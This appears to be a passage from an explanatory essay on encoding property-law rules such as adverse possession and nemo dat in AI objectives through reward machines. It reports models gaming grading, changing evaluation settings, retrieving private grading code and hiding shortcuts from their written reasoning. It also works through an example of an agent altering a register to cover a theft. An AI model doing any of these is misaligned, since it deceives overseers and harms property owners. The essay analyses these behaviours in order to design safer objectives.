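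Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise. But even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate.

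Property raises a similar problem, because the same stolen painting can have different owners under Spanish and Californian law. An agent that works in both jurisdictions needs a state representation that includes the governing law as well as the painting's history.

### The forum debate about states and histories

AI safety researchers have debated on internet forums the related question of whether a rational agent must have goals about future states only. Steven Byrnes's *consequentialism and corrigibility* describes the two posts that started much of the debate. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes money. His example was a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap it back. An agent that avoids such waste will act as if it were maximising a numerical score, or utility function,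 over future states.

Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that if the score covers whole histories, any behaviour is the best possible under some score. For example, the diner may enjoy swapping pizzas. Ngo largely agreed, and noted that no theorem about consistency requires the score to cover states instead of histories. He later lost confidence in his definitions, though not in the main argument. Grace disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that the need for consistency still pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

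Shah and Ngo seem right that a perfectly rational system can treat a bought watch differently from a stolen one. This narrower point is the one that matters for property. But a history-based objective can justify any behaviour, so choosing one settles very little. Someone still has to specify which histories give title, a task Nozick left unfinished.

A goal about the final state can also permit wrongs along the way. Byrnes contrasts "humans will remain in control" with "humans will eventually wind up in control". An AI system could satisfy the second by taking control and giving it back later. Similarly, an agent that judges outcomes only by who has which car at midnight could take a neighbour's car for the afternoon and return it that evening.

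A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that states and histories are harder to separate than this suggests, because states contain records. If somebody writes every event in a logbook, a goal about the past can become a goal about the logbook's contents. Land registries work the same way.

### Carrying a summary forward

The agent doesn't need its whole history if its state includes the part that matters. For a reward that the agent should receive only the first time it reaches a goal, Thiébaux and colleagues add one bit to the state to record whether the agent has reached the goal before. The reward then depends only on the enlarged state, so standard methods work again.

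One bit is also enough for a simple version of nemo dat. The bit for Ben's watch changes to 1 when somebody steals the watch, stays at 1 however many times the watch changes hands, and returns to 0 when Ben gets it back. To follow Italian law, a programmer would add a rule that American law leaves out, which sets the bit to 0 when an honest buyer pays for the watch.

A reward machine is a more general version of this idea. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, describe it as a finite automaton, which is a device with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. A separate labelling function turns each observation into events, such as "theft" or "sale". The machine then moves according to the rule

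uₜ₊₁ = δ(uₜ, eₜ),

where uₜ is its present state, eₜ is the latest event, and δ is the table of moves. Each move also has a reward. The pair (s, u), the visible scene together with the machine's state, contains everything that the reward depends on.

Consider a simplified rule that gives land to anyone who holds it openly and without permission for ten years. Suppose each year counts as one of three events:

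- **Held:** the possessor held the land openly and without permission all year.
- **Interrupted:** the possessor left, or the owner sued or gave permission.
- **Paused:** the possessor stayed, but the period did not run, perhaps because the owner was a child.

| Years counted so far | After a held year | After an interrupted year | After a paused year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | One more | 0 | No change |
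| 9 | Title passed | 0 | No change |
| Title passed | Title passed | Title passed | Title passed |

The machine has 11 states, which are the counter values from 0 to 9 and "title passed". With three possible events a year, there are 3^10 = 59,049 different ten-year histories. Of these, 29,525 leave the counter at 0, and only one, ten held years in a row, ends with title passing. After fifty years there are about 7 × 10^23 possible histories, but the machine still has 11 states.

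An agent that collects rent from the land could use this machine directly. It would earn a reward for paying the original owner while the machine is in one of the first ten states, and for paying the possessor once title has passed. It would never need to look up what happened in any particular year. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends reward machines for similar reasons. It notes that ordinary reward functions can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless somebody has carefully built the relevant history into the state.

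### What the summary discards

A count of 4 can mean that the possessor arrived four years ago, that they arrived twelve years ago and the period was on hold for eight of those years, or that the owner interrupted a nine-year stay and the possessor began again. The machine stores no names, dates or reasons. Its events also leave out what the possessor believed, so it treats a knowing trespasser the same as a neighbour who misread a fence.

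The summary is enough only while the rule stays the same. Spain's prescription period for the Pissarro ended in 1996 if the museum's foundation had acted in good faith. A machine built for Spanish law could have stored only "title passed". When California changed its law in 2024, the court needed to know how Lilly Neubauer had lost the painting and when Claude Cassirer had found it, which the machine would not have recorded.

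Mistakes cause the same trouble. Suppose title passes after ten held years in a row, and the old owner later proves that the third was interrupted. The correct count at the end of the tenth year was 7, but nobody can work that out from the words "title passed". A designer should therefore keep the full list of events, even if the agent normally uses only the summary. The list takes little storage, and people need to consult it only in a dispute.

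### More expressive machines

A reward machine can count to a fixed number such as ten, but it can't handle a rule such as "every taking must have a matching return" if there is no limit on the number of takings. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this with a language that has its own memory, which allows unlimited counting and conditions with parameters. Parameters would be useful for property because the same rule applies to every plot. With ordinary reward machines, an agent that looks after ten plots needs ten separate counters, and if each runs from zero to ten, they have 11^10, or about 26 billion, combinations.

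*About Time: Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Timed Reward Machines* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. The possession rule then needs only a clock that restarts at each interruption and a condition that title passes when the clock reaches ten years. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it passes the largest limit in the rules, so a possession of 60 years needs no more memory than one of 11. But these clocks can only restart, not stop, so periods when the count is paused would need extra states.

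Their agents can also choose to wait before acting. An agent rewarded for gaining title could learn to hide a painting until the period runs out, as a plain time limit encourages dishonest people to do.

Training usually restarts an agent's environment repeatedly, but a piece of land has only one history. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for agents that learn over one uninterrupted lifetime. It works for objectives that no finite run of early events can put out of reach. "Eventually somebody holds the land for ten undisturbed years" is such an objective, but "nobody ever steals the land" isn't, because one theft violates it permanently. The method therefore suits rules that let time cure an old defect in title better than it suits strict nemo dat.

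An ordinary reward machine also assigns a fixed reward to each move between its states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) lets that reward vary randomly, which might suit a compensation rule when valuers disagree.

None of these designs is best for everything. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They proved that when reward machines are compared with any one of several other methods, each can express tasks that the other can't. They suspect that the most expressive methods are generally too hard to use in training.

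### Mislabelled events

All of this assumes that the labelling function identifies events correctly. According to *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), most researchers have assumed that it does this perfectly. That assumption is reasonable in a simple computer game, where a program can check directly whether a player has picked up a key, but much less so for possession of land, since a tenant's garden may look exactly like a squatter's.

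Small errors build up, as they do in a chain of title. If the labelling function gets each year right 98% of the time, it gets all ten years right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). If it wrongly labels one held year "interrupted", an honest possessor can lose nine years of progress.

Parac and Ardon measured this kind of damage. They had the same AI model write the reward machine from a plain description of the task and label what was happening in images. Its machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs and malformed in the other six. Labelling was harder for the model. When the researchers deliberately flipped 2% of the labels in a simple grid world, agents that treated every label as correct succeeded 55% of the time on one task and 70% on another.

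Agents that allowed for errors did better, succeeding 79% and 85% of the time. Their method assigns a probability to each state of the machine instead of choosing one. Suppose the counter is certainly at 9, and before looking, the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the possessor held the land this year and a 10% chance of an interruption. The labelling function reports an interruption in 95% of interrupted years and, by mistake, in 2% of held years. If it now reports one, the chance that the possessor really held the land is

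(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16%. An agent that trusted the label would reset the counter and forget the other possibility. One that kept the 16% could still correct itself if later evidence pointed the other way.

This works only if somebody knows how often the labelling function is wrong. Parac and Ardon estimated this by comparing its output with correct labels, but for old land disputes there may be no correct labels. The agent must also use the probabilities to decide whom to pay the rent to, and a person with a 16% chance of holding title may get nothing.

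### How much like a land register is this?

None of these papers is about property law, so any comparison with it is an inference, but the resemblance is close. An entry in a title register corresponds to the machine's state because it summarises past transfers and shows a buyer who owns the land now. The registrar acts as the labelling function and the table of moves, deciding whether a transfer is valid and changing the entry if it is. An archive of deeds is more like the full list of events, though a marketable title act lets buyers ignore most events more than forty years old.

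Besides relying on the summary, the law considers whether a buyer acted in good faith, warns owners, lets people sue, and compensates some of those who lose. These protections make it harder to profit from a false record, and they help people harmed by the record. An AI objective could reproduce some of them more easily than others.

Good faith depends partly on what a buyer knew, and designers can check some of that by logging every document an agent opens. But an agent that loses points for knowing about a theft has a reason not to look for one, or not to write down what it finds. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not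 mention more than tripled.

Constructive notice is a better model for designers because it doesn't depend on what the buyer actually knew. An objective could give an agent credit for a purchase only if the agent had first searched a specified list of registers. The agent would then gain nothing by staying ignorant, and nobody would have to guess at its state of mind.

A requirement to notify owners is also easy to specify. To imitate the English procedure, a designer could replace the final state of the possession machine with three: "may apply", "owner notified" and "title passed". The machine would then have 13 states instead of 11, and a timely objection would block the transfer. But this protects owners only if the letter reaches them. If the agent that benefits from silence also sends the letters and reads the replies, it may learn to use outdated addresses, so an independent registry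 should handle both tasks.

An objective can't supply people who are able to sue. A rival claimant has a strong reason to find any flaw in a title and may have evidence that is missing from the register. A designer can add an event called "successful challenge" that reverses an earlier move, but somebody outside the system still has to notice the problem, gather the evidence and persuade a judge. A better table of moves wouldn't have helped Louise Marshall, whose estate lost its land because she never learned of the fraud.

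Compensation also needs outside help, because taking points away from an agent doesn't pay damages to the former owner, who would still have neither the house nor its value. The money has to come from the agent's operator, an insurer or a fund.

A fixed penalty also resembles a liability rule, because the agent can take the property whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. To protect owners by a property rule, the objective must forbid the taking itself, and a designer might do better to block the transaction than to penalize it.

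### What if the agent can edit the record?

Byrnes answered the commenter's point about logbooks with two extreme cases. An agent that can hack the logbook will do so, but if nobody can hack it, the agent in effect has a goal about history, and the logbook is just part of how the designers built the agent. Real registers fall between these extremes, because clerks, lawyers and owners can all cause changes to them, sometimes fraudulently.

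Raising the penalty for theft may not deter an agent that can tamper with the record. Suppose an agent can gain 10 points by taking a house, and faces a 50% chance of a 30-point penalty. The expected penalty is 15 points, so the agent would lose more than it gains. Now suppose the agent can give up 1 point to alter the record, cutting the chance of detection to 10%. Its expected loss from stealing the house and covering it up is then 4 points, and it still gains 10. If the designer doubles the penalty to 60, the expected loss rises to only 7 points, which is still less than the gain. The penalty would have to be more than 90 points to deter the theft, and each increase also makes tampering more valuable.

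AI developers have seen models interfere with their own assessment. Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon tried, in rare cases during training, to game its grading. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, that five of its agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026. These incidents are good evidence that designers can't assume an agent will leave its scorekeeping alone, though they didn't involve property.

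The commenter on Byrnes's post thought the world contains too many records for anyone to alter them all consistently without being caught. That may be true, but the records protect an owner only if somebody compares them. Title registration makes one entry decisive to save human buyers the work of checking the rest, so a dishonest agent has only one entry to change.

A safer objective would compare the register with sources that the agent can't control, such as the owner's bank, the tax office and the people living in the house. It could also copy the rule that a registered owner who took part in a fraud gets no protection. The labelling function would then ignore any event for which the agent had produced the only evidence. Even this could fail if two agents supplied evidence for each other.

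### Acting fast and repeating mistakes

The legal time limits depend on people acting at roughly human speed. Ten years gives an owner time to visit a field, see a fence and find a lawyer. But the 11-state machine moves forward whenever it receives a label. If software supplied a "held" label every second instead of every year, title would pass in ten seconds. A clock like the one Roy and colleagues describe would prevent this if it measured calendar time and the agent couldn't change it.

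Buying and selling is a harder case, because the law sometimes protects an honest buyer at once. In the Alberta case of *Essery v Essery*, two minutes on the register were enough to defeat a wife's claim. An agent that made one sale a minute could make 1,440 sales before an owner who checks email once a day saw the registry's alert. If any of those sales cleared the title, the owner could claim only money. A mandatory delay before large transfers take effect would give owners time to respond, but it would also slow down honest sales.

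Speed also matters because many copies of one AI system may share the same flaw. Suppose 10,000 clerks each process one transfer, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake. They will make about 100 mistakes on average, and between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. Now suppose one AI model processes all 10,000 transfers, and there is a 1% chance that it misreads the form used for them in the same way every time. The average is still 100 mistakes, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

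A compensation fund that could cover 150 mistakes would be enough for the clerks' errors, but the model's first failure would bankrupt it. Testing the model on a few hundred transfers before using it on the rest would catch many such errors, as would having a different system check a sample of its work. But two systems that learned from similar data may misread the same form, and a sample will miss a flaw that appears only in rare documents.
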